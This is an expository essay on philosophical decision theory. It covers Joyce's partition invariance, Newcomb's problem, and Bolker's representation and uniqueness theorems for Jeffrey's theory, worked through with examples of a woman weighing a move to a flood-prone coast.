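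Joyce argues that no theory of rational choice is acceptable without partition invariance. His main reason is that people make all their real decisions in small worlds, where they consider a few possibilities and leave much unsettled within each one. Savage's rule is sure to give the right answer only if the state and the act together settle everything the agent cares about, and nobody describes a decision that fully. A theory that people can use therefore has to work with whatever partition they have.

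Joyce is a causal decision theorist, so he thinks an agent should judge acts by what they would bring about. But his criticism applies to his own theory too, since he notes that causal decision theory in its usual form is not partition invariant.

Newcomb's problem shows what can go wrong when states are weighted by their unconditional probabilities. An agent can take a closed box alone, or both the closed box and an open box that holds $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if he predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing otherwise. If the states are the two possible predictions, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more in each state, so this weighting favours taking both.

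The states could instead be "the prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong", with probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05. The same rule then values taking one box at $950,000 and taking both at (0.95 × $1,000) + (0.05 × $1,001,000) = $51,000, so it now recommends taking one box instead of both. A contributor to the forum thread *Decision theory and partition dependence* explains that the second partition is bad because the agent's choice affects whether the prediction is right. D has the same fault, because its truth depends on whether the woman's act matches something else.

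Joyce repairs the causal theory by calculating everything on the supposition that the agent performs the act A. Let PA be her probabilities on that supposition. For a causal theorist, they describe what she thinks would happen if she did A. They come from moving the probability of each world in which she doesn't do A to nearby worlds in which she does. For any state S, the value of "A and S" on this supposition is the average of the values of the worlds W in S, weighted by PA(W|S). The value of A is the average of these values, weighted by PA(S).

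The choice of partition makes no difference here, for the same reason as in Jeffrey's theory. PA(S) × PA(W|S) = PA(W) for any world W in S, so the sum is the total of PA(W)V(W) over all worlds, however we group them. In Newcomb's problem, the probability of a correct prediction now differs between the acts, because if the agent were to take one box, the prediction would be right only if the predictor had predicted one box, and if she were to take both, only if he had predicted both. Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more with either partition.

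Joyce's formula is Jeffrey's value formula with different probabilities. If "supposing A" means finding out that A is true, PA(S) is the ordinary conditional probability P(S|A), and the result is V(A). If it means imagining that A were done, the result is the causal theorist's value. Joyce concludes that causal and evidential theorists agree about how value works and disagree only about which kind of supposition to use when judging an act. He rejects Jeffrey's rule for choosing, but thinks every decision theory needs Jeffrey's account of belief and desire.

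This conclusion depends on the claims that a theory of value on a supposition must be partition invariant and that any such theory must have the form of Jeffrey's formula. Joyce supports the first claim with the argument about small worlds but only asserts the second. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, Weirich gives another reason for the first. If different accurate descriptions of a problem favour different acts, coming out best under one description can't make an act rational, because other acts come out best under other descriptions.

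### The case for a privileged partition

Joyce names David Lewis and Howard Sobel as causal theorists who are willing to do without full partition invariance. Lewis knew that the unconditional rule could fail badly with some partitions. Suppose each state contains only worlds that are equally good. Every act then has the same value in a given state, so the rule gives every act the same expected value overall, even if one is wise and another disastrous.

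Lewis's answer was to allow only one kind of state, the dependency hypothesis. This is a complete account of which of the things that matter to the agent her present acts would affect, and in what way. "I pass only if I study" is a rough version of one. Anyone who accepts this restriction can reject the states in the bad examples. In a theory about the effects of acts, there is good reason to distinguish states that describe those effects from states that mix them up with the act.

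In *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, Gallow considers partitions in which each state, together with an act, fixes the objective chance of every result. He assumes that the agent's probabilities, given the act and the state, match those chances. If one such partition refines another, both give every act the same value. This is because dividing a state further can't change the chances that it and the act already fix, so each part has the same value as the whole.

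The forum contributor goes further and calls the difference between the two approaches cosmetic. Joyce's formula accepts any partition, but the agent must first know how likely each state would be if she did each act. From that, she can work out what her acts don't affect and build a partition like Lewis's. She can also start with such a partition and calculate how likely any state would be if she did each act. The contributor doesn't prove that the two procedures always match, but they do in Newcomb's problem. The agent needs the same causal beliefs for both.

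This reply weakens partition invariance as a reason to prefer Joyce's version of causal theory to Lewis's, but the two still differ in practice. Under Joyce's, a woman deciding whether to move can ask how likely a flood would be at the coast without first listing every way her future might depend on her choice.

Lewis's theory still relies on Jeffrey's account of value. Lewis's rule multiplies the probability of each dependency hypothesis K by V(A and K), and a hypothesis about chances usually leaves open what will happen. Lewis therefore calculates V(A and K) by averaging the values of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their conditional probabilities. Gallow notes that, by Lewis's definition, this average is the same for any partition.

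## What must preferences be like for such values to exist?

The woman thinking about the coast started with probabilities and values. Most people can't readily state such numbers, but they can often say which of two pieces of news they would rather hear. A representation theorem gives conditions under which a ranking of this kind can be represented by probabilities and values, even if the agent has never calculated any. One proposition then ranks above another exactly when it has the higher value, and the values obey the value formula.

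Bolker proved such a theorem for Jeffrey's theory. According to Jeffrey's *Axiomatizing the logic of decision* (1978), the theorem came before *The Logic of Decision* and made the book possible. Joyce calls it the "gold standard" among results of its kind and stresses that its axioms constrain preferences alone. None of the axioms refers to how confident the agent is of anything.

### The propositions that the agent ranks

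The agent ranks every proposition in a Boolean algebra except the contradiction. Bolker's theorem requires this algebra to be atomless and complete.

Atomlessness means that every proposition except the contradiction can be divided further. For every such proposition A, some proposition B implies A but is neither A nor the contradiction.

An algebra is complete if, for any finite or infinite set of mutually exclusive propositions in it, it also contains the proposition that at least one of them is true. Every Boolean algebra meets this condition for finite sets.

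Suppose a dart is equally likely to land anywhere along a one-metre line, and the thrower wins a pound for each centimetre between the dart and the left-hand end. Each proposition says that the dart lands in a certain region, which may consist of many separate stretches. If we treat regions as the same when they differ only by a set of points with zero total length, the algebra of these propositions is complete. It is also atomless, because any stretch, however short, divides into shorter ones. The value of a region is the average prize in it, so landing between 20 and 40 centimetres from that end is worth £30.

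### Ordering, averaging and continuity

Write A > B if the agent prefers A to B, and A ~ B if she is indifferent between them. The ordering axiom has two parts:

- For any A and B, either A > B, B > A or A ~ B.
- If A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.

An ordering that satisfies the first part is also called complete, but this has nothing to do with the completeness of the algebra.

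The averaging axiom concerns any A and B that exclude each other:

- If A > B, then A > (A or B) > B.
- If A ~ B, then A ~ (A or B) ~ B.

*Desirability relations in Savage's model of decision making* (Samet and Schmeidler, 2022) gives the example of Eve, who has sent a paper to a journal. She prefers acceptance to a request for revision, and a request for revision to rejection. By the averaging axiom, "accepted or rejected" ranks below acceptance and above rejection. The axiom does not determine whether it ranks above a request for revision, because that depends on how likely acceptance is.

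Continuity requires that as the propositions in an infinite sequence A1, A2, A3 and so on approach a proposition A, their places in the ranking approach A's place. Either each proposition implies the next, and A is the proposition that at least one of them is true, or each follows from the next, and A is the proposition that all of them are true. In the second case A must not be the contradiction. If X > A > Y, then X > An > Y must hold for every An from some point onwards.

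An agent who refuses all trade-offs can break this axiom. Suppose a woman ranks propositions by how unlikely they make a flood, and considers her neighbours only to break ties. Let A be "I move, escape a flood and like my neighbours" and Y be "I move, escape a flood and dislike my neighbours". Neither involves a flood, so A > Y. Now let D1, D2 and so on be propositions in which she moves and is flooded, where each implies the one before and is half as probable. Let An be "A or Dn". Every An carries some risk of a flood, so Y > An however small that risk is. Her ranking satisfies the averaging axiom, but ordinary numbers cannot represent it, because a flood would have to be infinitely bad.

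### Impartiality and the test for equal probability

The impartiality axiom applies to mutually exclusive events A, B and C, where A ~ B but not A ~ C. It requires that if (A or C) ~ (B or C), then (A or D) ~ (B or D) for every D that excludes both A and B.

The idea behind it is a test for whether two equally good propositions are equally probable. Let a be the value of both A and B, and let c be the value of C. The value formula gives

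V(A or C) = a + (c − a) × P(C) / [P(A) + P(C)].

Replacing P(A) with P(B) gives V(B or C). Since c and a differ, "A or C" and "B or C" have the same value exactly when A and B have the same probability.

Suppose A and B are each worth 4, with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.2, and C is worth −2 and has a probability of 0.1. Then "A or C" is worth 1 and "B or C" is worth 2, because B is more probable than A and so has more weight in the average with C. If C were worth 10 instead, "A or C" would be worth 7 and "B or C" only 6, because B's greater weight would pull the average further below 10. Either way, someone who knew only the agent's ranking could tell that she thinks B more probable than A.

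Impartiality requires that if A and B test as equally probable with one third proposition, they do so with any other. Samet and Schmeidler adopt a similar axiom, persistency, which also covers cases where one event tests as more likely than the other.

An agent can satisfy every other axiom and still violate this one. Suppose she counts disappointments double. She values an event at the number x for which the probability-weighted gains above x equal twice the probability-weighted shortfalls below x. For her, A has a probability of 0.15 and every part of it is worth 0. B has a probability of 0.2, and its two equally likely parts are worth 4 and −2. She also values B at 0, because 0.1 × 4 = 2 × (0.1 × 2). We can test A and B with C, which is worth 4 and has a probability of 0.1, and with D, which is worth −2 and has a probability of 0.15.

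| Third proposition | Value combined with A | Value combined with B |
|---|---|---|
| C | 1 | 1 |
| D | −1.33 | −1 |

A and B are equally probable by the test with C, but not by the test with D. How much B counts in a combination depends on what she combines it with, whereas in Jeffrey's theory it depends only on B's probability.

### Does impartiality presuppose the theory?

Broome finds the axiom unsatisfactory in one respect. The test works because the value of "A or C" is a probability-weighted average. But this averaging is part of expected utility theory, which the axioms are supposed to establish.

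Broome adds that Savage's fourth postulate has the same fault. To test whether two events E and F are equally probable, Savage takes two prizes that are not equally good, such as a car and a goat. One gamble gives the car if E happens and the goat if F happens, and the other gamble swaps the prizes. If the agent is indifferent between the gambles, E and F count as equally probable. The fourth postulate requires the answer to be the same for any such pair of prizes. Again, the reason to trust this test is that the value of a gamble is a probability-weighted average. He concludes that impartiality and Savage's postulate are equally unsatisfactory.

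This puts Jeffrey's theory in the same position as its main rival but doesn't remove the circularity. The axiom can't be justified by the weaker idea that a more probable part has more influence on the whole. The agent who counts disappointments double can accept that idea, since making A more probable always brings "A or C" closer in value to A for her too, but she still violates impartiality. To show that she is irrational, we would need a reason to think that influence should depend on probability alone, and the axiom doesn't provide one.

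Bolker acknowledged how much the impartiality axiom contributes. In his notes for the 1998 *The Logic of Decision* symposium, he compared it to the parallel postulate, the axiom of Euclid's geometry that other consistent geometries reject. He also called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". Other theories often assume a device with known probabilities, such as a fair coin. Under impartiality, two equally good propositions that pass the test can be used in place of heads and tails.

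### Bolker's existence theorem

Suppose the algebra is complete and atomless and the agent's preferences satisfy the four axioms. Bolker's theorem says that there are then a probability measure P and a signed measure W such that, for all A and B other than the contradiction, A is at least as good as B exactly when

W(A) / P(A) ≥ W(B) / P(B).

Both measures add up over mutually exclusive propositions, but a signed measure can be negative. The value of A is the quotient W(A) / P(A), so W(A) is the product of A's probability and its value. If A and B exclude each other, then

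V(A or B) = [W(A) + W(B)] / [P(A) + P(B)],

which is the value formula written with W. The theorem guarantees at least one pair of measures; the next section explains why there are usually many.

The proof is complicated, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, there seems to be no introduction to it for students. Bolker, in *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, explains its central idea with a function that he named after Jeffrey. For any number x and proposition A, let

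j(x, A) = xP(A) − P(A)V(A) = P(A)[x − V(A)].

We can think of x as a standard. The function is positive when A falls short of the standard, negative when A exceeds it, and zero when x = V(A). In the coastal example, it takes these values:

| Proposition | x = −20 | x = 0 | x = 4 | x = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I move and my home floods | 0 | 2 | 2.4 | 3 |
| I move and my home does not flood | −12 | −4 | −2.4 | 0 |
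| I move | −12 | −2 | 0 | 3 |

The top two entries in every column add up to the bottom one because, for a fixed x, the function is a signed measure. The numbers rise along every row, and each row reaches zero when x equals the value of its proposition (−20, 10 and 4).

Bolker argues in the other direction. He starts from a ranking that satisfies averaging and continuity, and shows that some function j has these two features. The values of propositions are then the points at which j is zero.

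To see why averaging matters, we can fix a level in the ranking, such as the level of "I move". We say that a proposition above this level balances one below it if the two exclude each other and the proposition that one or the other is true falls exactly at the level. In the table, moving without a flood balances moving with one. Suppose A1 and A2 are above the level, B1 and B2 are below it, and all four are mutually exclusive. Suppose also that A1 balances both B1 and B2, and A2 balances B1. If balancing compares sizes, A2 should also balance B2.

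Averaging guarantees that "A2 or B2" is at the level. "A1 or B2" and "A2 or B1" are both at the level, so the disjunction of all four propositions is too. "A1 or B1" is also at the level, so if "A2 or B2" were above or below it, averaging would put the disjunction of all four above or below it as well, which is impossible. The agent's preferences therefore work like a pair of scales, and because the algebra is atomless, there are always smaller pieces to weigh.

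At this stage the function need not come from a probability and a value, since the agent who counts disappointments double has such a function too. Only the points where j is zero affect the ranking, so we can multiply j(x, A) by any positive function of x, provided that the result still rises with x. Bolker asked what the other values of j mean for decision theory and left the question as a challenge.

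### What impartiality adds, and a third dimension

For each level x, the function j gives a signed measure on the propositions. If j comes from a probability P and a value, these measures all have the form xP − W, so each is a combination of P and W, and together they span a two-dimensional space. Bolker proves that the span is two-dimensional exactly when the ranking is impartial.

Suppose "A or C" and "B or C" are both at level x. Then j(x, A) and j(x, B) must both equal −j(x, C), so A and B have the same weight on the scales at that level. Impartiality requires that if two equally good propositions have the same weight at one level, they have the same weight at every other level where a third proposition can be used to compare them.

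Bolker wondered whether there might be a decision theory with weaker assumptions. He asked for interesting rankings that satisfy averaging and have a three-dimensional space, and for a condition like impartiality that would pick them out.

The agent who counts disappointments double provides an example, if every event consists of parts that are worth −2, 0 or 4 to her. For x between −2 and 4, her function is

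j(x, A) = 2(x + 2)P(A and bad) + kxP(A and middling) + (x − 4)P(A and good),

where "bad", "middling" and "good" are the propositions that things turn out to be worth −2, 0 and 4, and k is 2 when x is positive and 1 otherwise. The change in k at zero prevents us from building all her measures out of only two, so we need three. Her case doesn't answer Bolker's request for a general condition.

### Propositions with probability zero

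The averaging axiom excludes every proposition with probability zero except the contradiction. If the agent preferred A to a proposition B with probability zero, "A or B" would tie with A instead of ranking below it. As Broome notes, the axiom rules out infinite values for a similar reason. If A were infinitely good and B only finitely good, "A or B" would also be infinitely good, so it would again tie with A.

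This exclusion affects ordinary measurements. The probability that a dart lands exactly at the midpoint of the line is zero, although it could land there. The algebra in the dart example avoids the problem by treating the midpoint as a region of no size, so "the dart lands exactly at the midpoint" counts as the contradiction. Little is lost, because no measurement could establish that the dart had landed exactly there.

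Excluding events with probability zero matters more for an agent who is certain what she will do. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, considers someone who has irrevocably chosen one act and wants to say which of the others would have been second best. The others all have probability zero, so Bolker's theorem gives them no values to compare. Joyce therefore uses Rényi–Popper measures, which can define a probability given B even when B has probability zero, and proves a new theorem for them.

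Other authors keep propositions of probability zero in the algebra but leave them out of the ranking. Fishburn reports in *Subjective Expected Utility* that Jeffrey modified Bolker's axioms in 1978 to accommodate such propositions. Samet and Schmeidler show how to identify them from preferences. They call an event null if adding any part of it to other events, or removing any part from them, never changes how those events compare. Their versions of the ordering and averaging axioms apply only to non-null events. The agent can then keep "the dart lands exactly at the midpoint" as a separate proposition, but she still has no value for it.

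### Agents with gaps in their preferences

A ranking that comes from an agent's probabilities and values must be transitive, averaging, impartial and, if the probabilities add up over infinite sequences as Bolker's do, continuous. Joyce points out that the other requirements, that the agent can compare any two propositions and that her algebra is atomless, aren't necessary. An agent could have probabilities and values for only a few propositions and meet neither requirement.

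Nobody has a preference between every pair of propositions. Bradley says the standard theory suits people in a state of "opinionated equilibrium", who have formed a judgment on everything relevant to their decision and thought through what follows from those judgments. He thinks people are rarely in that state and that rationality doesn't require them to have an opinion about everything.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* reports that many philosophers don't think rationality requires complete preferences, because they think it makes demands only on the judgments a person actually holds. Most decision theorists follow Jeffrey in requiring only that preferences be coherently extendible, meaning that any gaps could be filled without breaking the other requirements.

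An incomplete ranking can still fail this weaker demand. Suppose a woman prefers moving with a flood to staying where she is, and also prefers moving without a flood to staying, but prefers staying to moving. She has never compared the two ways of moving, so the averaging axiom doesn't apply directly. But however she compared them, the axiom would then require moving to rank between them or level with both, and so above staying. No completion of her ranking is therefore coherent. If she merely had no preference between a flood and losing her job, she could fill that gap in either direction and her ranking would remain coherent.

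Joyce uses extendibility to defend both completeness and atomlessness, and argues that some rival theories have no such defence. Fishburn's theory of conditional utility, for example, requires that for any two events there be some act the agent would prefer given the first event to the same act given the second. Joyce says there is no such act if the first event is an asteroid destroying all life on earth in the next five minutes and the second is a thousand years of peace and prosperity. The agent can fill a gap in her preferences by making up her mind, but that wouldn't make such an act possible.

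The defence addresses only the objection that Bolker's axioms require too many preferences. It gives the agent who counts disappointments double no reason to stop, because she will ask why a good completion of her ranking must be impartial.

Allowing gaps in the ranking also weakens the theorem's conclusion, because a ranking with gaps usually has many coherent completions, each with its own probabilities and values. Bradley therefore bases a theory of agents with imprecise beliefs and desires on coherently extendible preferences.

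### Agents with finitely many distinctions

The woman's four combinations of moving and flooding generate an algebra of 16 propositions. This algebra isn't atomless, because "I move and my home floods" has no smaller part in the algebra. She still has probabilities and values, so we might hope to drop atomlessness and keep the other axioms.

They would then be too weak. Suppose the agent who counts disappointments double has an algebra generated by A, B, C and D, with no finer distinctions, and the probability of A rises from 0.15 to 0.2. A and B are still both worth 0 to her, but "A or C" is now worth 0.8 and "B or C" is worth 1, while "A or D" is worth −1.2 and "B or D" is worth −1.

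Her ranking satisfies all four axioms. Impartiality applies only when the test produces a tie, and here it never does. Yet no probabilities fit her ranking. She ranks "A or C" below "B or C", and since C is better than A and B, the value formula implies that A is more probable than B. She also ranks "A or D" below "B or D", and since D is worse than A and B, the formula implies that A is less probable than B. In an atomless algebra, we could trim A until "A or C" tied with "B or C", and the test with D would then show that her ranking violates impartiality.

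Persistency would catch this case, because it also applies when there is no tie. Samet and Schmeidler give seven axioms that are necessary and sufficient for a probability and a utility function, but the axioms don't cover finite algebras. One axiom requires that, whenever E > F, we can divide all the possibilities into finitely many parts so small that changing E or F within any one part leaves E > F. This requires fine distinctions in the ranking rather than in the algebra. Unlike Bolker, Samet and Schmeidler also assume a finite list of outcomes, each equally good however it comes about.

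Exact conditions for finite algebras are hard to find because the problem involves products of unknowns. A is at least as good as B exactly when W(A)P(B) ≥ W(B)P(A), and both W and P are unknown. In simpler problems of this kind, each preference gives an inequality in which unknown numbers are only added or subtracted, and such a system has a solution unless some of the inequalities combine to give a contradiction. This test for a solution doesn't apply directly when the unknowns are multiplied.

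Domotor (1978), in *Axiomatization of Jeffrey utilities*, gave necessary and sufficient conditions, using a separation argument. The paper also uses number systems that extend the real numbers to include infinitely small ones. Such numbers could represent the preferences of the woman who refuses any extra risk of a flood, by making the difference between good and bad neighbours infinitely small compared with the difference between a flood and no flood.

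Fishburn thinks exact conditions for theories of this sort are bound to include complicated axioms with little intuitive appeal. His example is Richter's condition for a finite version of Savage's theory, which can't be stated without abstract algebra. Theorists therefore tend to choose simple axioms and assume a rich set of things for the agent to rank, as Bolker did.

Coherent extendibility is one way to apply Bolker's simple axioms to a finite agent. We can add to the woman's algebra an endless series of coin tosses that she considers fair and doesn't care about. The first toss divides each of her four cases in two, the second divides each part again, and so on without end. Every part has the same value as the whole case. After we add the infinite combinations and discard those with probability zero, the larger algebra is complete and atomless, and her ranking of it satisfies all of Bolker's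 axioms.

Any finite ranking that comes from probabilities and values can be extended this way to a larger one that satisfies Bolker's axioms, provided that only the contradiction has probability zero. Conversely, if a finite ranking extends to a larger one that satisfies the axioms, Bolker's theorem supplies probabilities and values for the larger ranking, and these also fit the original. So a finite agent's ranking comes from probabilities and values exactly when it could be part of a ranking that satisfies the axioms. Finding out whether a particular ranking meets this condition still requires solving the inequalities.

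## Do preferences settle an agent's probabilities?

Preferences settle an agent's probabilities only in part. Bolker's existence theorem guarantees that at least one assignment of probabilities and values fits a coherent ranking, but usually many others fit it too. Two people can therefore rank all possible news in the same order and still disagree about how likely a flood is.

### The uniqueness theorem

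In 1966 Bolker published a theorem that describes all the pairs that fit. It applies to an agent who has a complete, atomless algebra and isn't indifferent between everything. Suppose P gives her probabilities, and W gives the product of probability and value for each proposition. Then P' and W' represent the same ranking exactly when

W' = aW + bP and P' = cW + dP

for some numbers a, b, c and d, where ad − bc is positive, P' is 1 for the certain proposition, and P' is positive for every proposition except the contradiction.

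The formulas become simpler if the certain proposition has a value of 0 in both versions, as Broome assumes. Then b = 0 and d = 1, and since W = PV,

P' = P(cV + 1) and V' = aV / (cV + 1).

Here a must be positive, and cV + 1 must be positive for every proposition the agent ranks. The number a only changes the unit of value, which other expected utility theories also allow. The number c has no counterpart in those theories, and it changes probabilities as well as values.

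P' still obeys the probability rules. P and PV both add up over exclusive propositions, so P' = P + cPV does too. For the certain proposition, cPV is 0, so P' is still 1. The ranking also stays the same. If a = 1 and V1 / (cV1 + 1) > V2 / (cV2 + 1), multiplying both sides by the two positive denominators gives V1 + cV1V2 > V2 + cV1V2, so V1 > V2.

The table applies the formulas to the example of the woman who may move to the coast, with a = 1 and c = 0.02. It lists the propositions from best to worst.

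| Proposition | P | V | P' | V' |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M and not-F | 0.4 | 10 | 0.48 | 8.33 |
| M (I move) | 0.5 | 4 | 0.54 | 3.70 |
| not-F | 0.8 | 3.75 | 0.86 | 3.49 |
| not-M and not-F | 0.4 | −2.5 | 0.38 | −2.63 |
| not-M | 0.5 | −4 | 0.46 | −4.35 |
| not-M and F | 0.1 | −10 | 0.08 | −12.5 |
| F (my home floods) | 0.2 | −15 | 0.14 | −21.43 |
| M and F | 0.1 | −20 | 0.06 | −33.33 |

The propositions are in the same order in both value columns. Under the new numbers, the woman thinks good things are more likely and bad things less likely, but she minds the bad things more. She gives a flood at the coast a probability of 0.06 instead of 0.1 and a value of −33.33 instead of −20. The product is −2 either way, so the flood lowers the value of moving just as it did before.

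Several of her opinions have changed, though. She used to consider moving and staying equally likely, and now she considers moving more likely. She used to put the risk of a flood at 20% whether she moved or not. Now she puts it at 0.06 / 0.54, or about 11%, if she moves, and 0.08 / 0.46, or about 17%, if she stays. Moving is also no longer as far above her average expectation as staying is below it. Someone who knew only her ranking couldn't tell whether she held the old opinions or the new ones.

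### How much the ranking leaves open

To work out how far her probabilities could vary, we first add the endless series of coin tosses from the last section, because her four cases alone are too few for Bolker's theorem. Her values still run from −20 to 10, so c must lie between −0.1 and 0.05 for cV + 1 to stay positive. Her probability of moving could then be anything between 0.3 and 0.6, and her probability of a flood anything between 0.05 and 0.5.

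Her preferences do even less to settle the risk of a flood if she moves. It could be anything between 0 and 1, because moving with a flood is the worst of her cases and moving without one is the best. Changing c raises the probability of one and lowers that of the other, and as c nears either limit, one of them loses almost all its probability.

Some facts stay the same whatever c is. If two propositions have the same value, the formula multiplies their probabilities by the same number, so the ratio of those probabilities doesn't change. A proposition with value 0, such as "the first toss lands heads", keeps its original probability. Some comparisons between propositions of different value also hold for every c. For example, escaping a flood is always more probable than having one, since its probability can't fall below 0.5.

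An agent's preferences can settle some comparisons of probability and leave others open. For example, a man might win a bathing suit that is worth 3 to him in a hot summer and 1 in a cool one. He ranks "hot and no suit" equal to "cool and no suit", so an observer can use the impartiality test to find that he considers them equally probable. The observer can't do the same for hot and cool summers as a whole. If the man has an even chance of winning the suit in either kind of summer, his preferences fit any probability of a hot summer between 0.375 and 0.75.

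Broome reports that, according to Bolker and Jeffrey, other theories determine an agent's probabilities more precisely because they start from more preferences, including preferences about gambles that attach any outcome to any state. In Jeffrey's theory, propositions combine only with the probabilities they already have, so the agent's preferences contain less information.

### Events as arrows

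The theorem is easier to see if we draw each event as an arrow from the origin, with its probability P as the horizontal coordinate and the product PV as the vertical one. "M and F" is then the arrow (0.1, −2) and "M and not-F" is (0.4, 4). Both coordinates add over exclusive events, so the arrow for the event that one or the other happens is the sum of their arrows. Adding these two gives (0.5, 2), the arrow for M. An event's value is the slope of its arrow, which for M is 2 / 0.5 = 4. The certain proposition is the arrow (1, 0), which is horizontal.

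The ranking depends only on the arrows' slopes, and better events have greater slopes. All the arrows point to the right because probabilities are positive. Changing c slides the tip of each arrow sideways by c times its height. With c = 0.02, the tip of the arrow for M moves from (0.5, 2) to (0.54, 2). This changes the slopes but preserves their order, as long as no arrow crosses the vertical.

We could also turn the whole drawing around the origin, which keeps the arrows in the same order, again provided that none crosses the vertical. Abram Demski calls this a "Jeffrey-Bolker rotation" in his write-up of an idea of Scott Garrabrant's, which grew out of an observation by Vladimir Nesov. The certain proposition's arrow is no longer horizontal, so we rescale the probabilities and add a constant to the values to restore the usual conventions. The result is Bolker's formula again. Turning the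 woman's arrows clockwise by about 1.15 degrees gives exactly the new probabilities in the table, and the new values multiplied by 1.0004. She could turn them by up to about 2.9 degrees clockwise or 5.7 degrees anticlockwise.

The rotation suggests that probability and value are two coordinates of a single thing, the agent's preferences, and that the choice of axes is partly conventional. One objection is that the rotation shows only that a preference ranking alone doesn't determine probabilities and values. Suppose the woman got her 20% flood risk from a current map. She then has a reason to believe that figure but not 11% or 17%, so the rotated numbers misdescribe her beliefs even though they fit her ranking.

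A defender of the rotation can point out that theories with a unique probability rule it out only by requiring preferences about artificial gambles. But this doesn't show that the woman has no definite belief about floods unless we also assume that her beliefs consist only of her preferences. The two coordinates aren't fully interchangeable anyway, because probabilities must be positive and values needn't be.

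In his notes for the 1998 symposium *The Logic of Decision*, Bolker describes the question using the two-dimensional space of measures that an impartial ranking generates. Any positive measure in that space can serve as the agent's probability once we scale it so that the certain proposition gets 1. If the positive measures all lie along one line, the probability is unique in the sense Bolker calls "classic". If they form a wedge, as the woman's do, the probability is unique only in the looser sense he calls "weird".

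### When values have no limit

A ranking does fix the probabilities if the agent's values are unbounded above and below, meaning that for any number, some proposition is worth more and another is worth less. Then c must be 0, because a positive c would make cV + 1 negative for a bad enough proposition, and a negative c would do so for a good enough one. Even c = 0.001 makes it −1 for a proposition worth −2,000. With c = 0, P' is the same as P, and V' differs from V only in its unit. In the drawing, some arrows come as close as we like to pointing straight up and others to pointing straight down, so turning them at all would push some past vertical.

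Values that are unbounded in only one direction don't have this effect, because a suitable c makes them bounded. If values rise without limit but never fall below −20, c = 0.02 keeps every new value below 50.

Conversely, a change of scale can make bounded values unbounded. In the dart example, the values of regions on the conventional scale lie strictly between −50 and 50. Landing in the last centimetre at the right-hand end, where the prizes are highest, has a probability of 0.01 and a value of 49.5. With c = −0.02, its probability becomes 0.0001 and its value 4,950, and smaller regions near that end have values as high as we like. The thrower's preferences haven't changed. Broome concludes from such cases that unbounded values need not mean extreme desirability.

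An agent whose values are unbounded in both directions is harder to describe. She cannot have a best or worst proposition, but neither does the thrower, whose values are bounded. According to Broome, Jeffrey gives an exact condition that is "intuitively opaque". Joyce thinks there are compelling reasons, such as the St. Petersburg game, against anyone having such preferences. If Joyce is right, a rational agent's preferences never fix her probabilities completely.

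### Adding beliefs to preferences

Joyce's own remedy is to give the agent a second ranking, of propositions by how confident she is in them. Her preferences commit her to part of this ranking. If every probability function that fits her preferences makes one proposition more probable than another, she must be more confident in the first. The woman, for example, must be more confident of escaping a flood than of having one.

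Her preferences don't settle the rest of her confidence ranking, and she could fill it in inconsistently. Suppose she is more confident that she will move than that a coin will land heads, and also more confident that she will not move than that it will land tails. No probability allows this, since moving and not moving can't both be more than 50% likely. But each opinion alone fits her preferences, the first with c = 0.02 and the second with c = −0.02. Joyce concludes that the laws of probability can't all come from constraints on preference, and that a theory of rationality must impose some of them on belief directly.

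The axioms Joyce adds come from Bruno de Finetti. They require that the agent can rank any two propositions by how confident she is of them, that her rankings are transitive, and that she is at least as confident of the certain proposition as of the contradiction. They also require that, if Z excludes both X and Y, she is at least as confident of X as of Y exactly when she is at least as confident of "X or Z" as of "Y or Z". In 1964 Villegas proved that these axioms, with a continuity condition and a requirement that propositions can always be divided, yield a unique probability. When that probability also has to fit her preferences, her values are unique apart from the choice of zero and unit.

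The woman needs to add very little to her preferences to settle her probabilities, because c is the only unknown. If she is equally confident of moving and of not moving, then 0.5(1 + 4c) = 0.5(1 − 4c), so c = 0. Any tie in confidence between two propositions of different value would also determine c.

We could avoid the extra axioms by claiming that a rational agent's only comparative beliefs are those her preferences reveal. Joyce rejects this because it makes her ability to hold beliefs depend on how strongly she feels. Suppose the woman also ranks a catastrophe worth −2,000 and a windfall worth 2,000, both so unlikely that they barely affect her other numbers. Then c must lie between −0.0005 and 0.0005, so her probability of moving must be between about 0.499 and 0.501. It would be strange if she could have a precise opinion about moving only because she had strong feelings about two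 remote possibilities. Joyce gives the example of a Buddhist who has extinguished every desire and so is indifferent between all propositions. Her preferences reveal nothing about her beliefs, but she can still think some events unlikely and treat some things as evidence for others.

### Preferences about conditionals

Bradley still starts from preferences alone, but he gives the agent more to rank. His algebra includes conditional prospects, such as "if it rains tomorrow, the trip to the seaside will be cancelled". A conditional prospect can pair a proposition with a probability different from the one it has by itself, and this is enough to determine c.

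We can form two prospects with a fair coin. The first is the ordinary proposition "the coin lands heads and I move, or it lands tails and I do not move". The second is the pair of conditionals "if the coin lands heads, I move, and if it lands tails, I do not move". In the first, moving and not moving have weights proportional to the woman's own probabilities for them. This proposition is worth 0 with both her original numbers and the new ones, since (0.54 × 3.70) + (0.46 × −4.35) = 0 apart from rounding.

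In the pair of conditionals, the weights come from the coin. The pair is worth (0.5 × 4) + (0.5 × −4) = 0 with the original numbers, but (0.5 × 3.70) + (0.5 × −4.35), or about −0.32, with the new ones. So we can ask her how she would feel about the news that the coin will decide. If she is indifferent between that news and the certain proposition, her original numbers are right. If she finds the news slightly bad, the new numbers may be right.

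Bradley's proof uses the agent's preferences to identify propositions that work like the toss of a fair coin. A proposition p qualifies if the agent doesn't care whether it is true, whichever of the other prospects comes true, and if she is indifferent between "A if p, B if not-p" and "B if p, A if not-p". With such propositions, Bradley can define the sum of two values and apply a standard theorem of measurement theory. The resulting probabilities are unique, and the values are unique up to a choice of unit once the certain proposition is assigned 0. Bradley sees it as an advantage that the method's assumptions, unlike Bolker's impartiality axiom, can be justified with little appeal to expected utility theory.

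This result requires a strong assumption about what the agent can rank. For any two propositions f and g, there must be some further condition h that makes "f and h" exactly as good as g. The woman would need a condition that made a flood at the coast as welcome as a dry home there. Bradley admits that the assumption is strong but regards it as a technical aid that doesn't distort the result. Joyce's asteroid example against Fishburn's theory also counts against this assumption.

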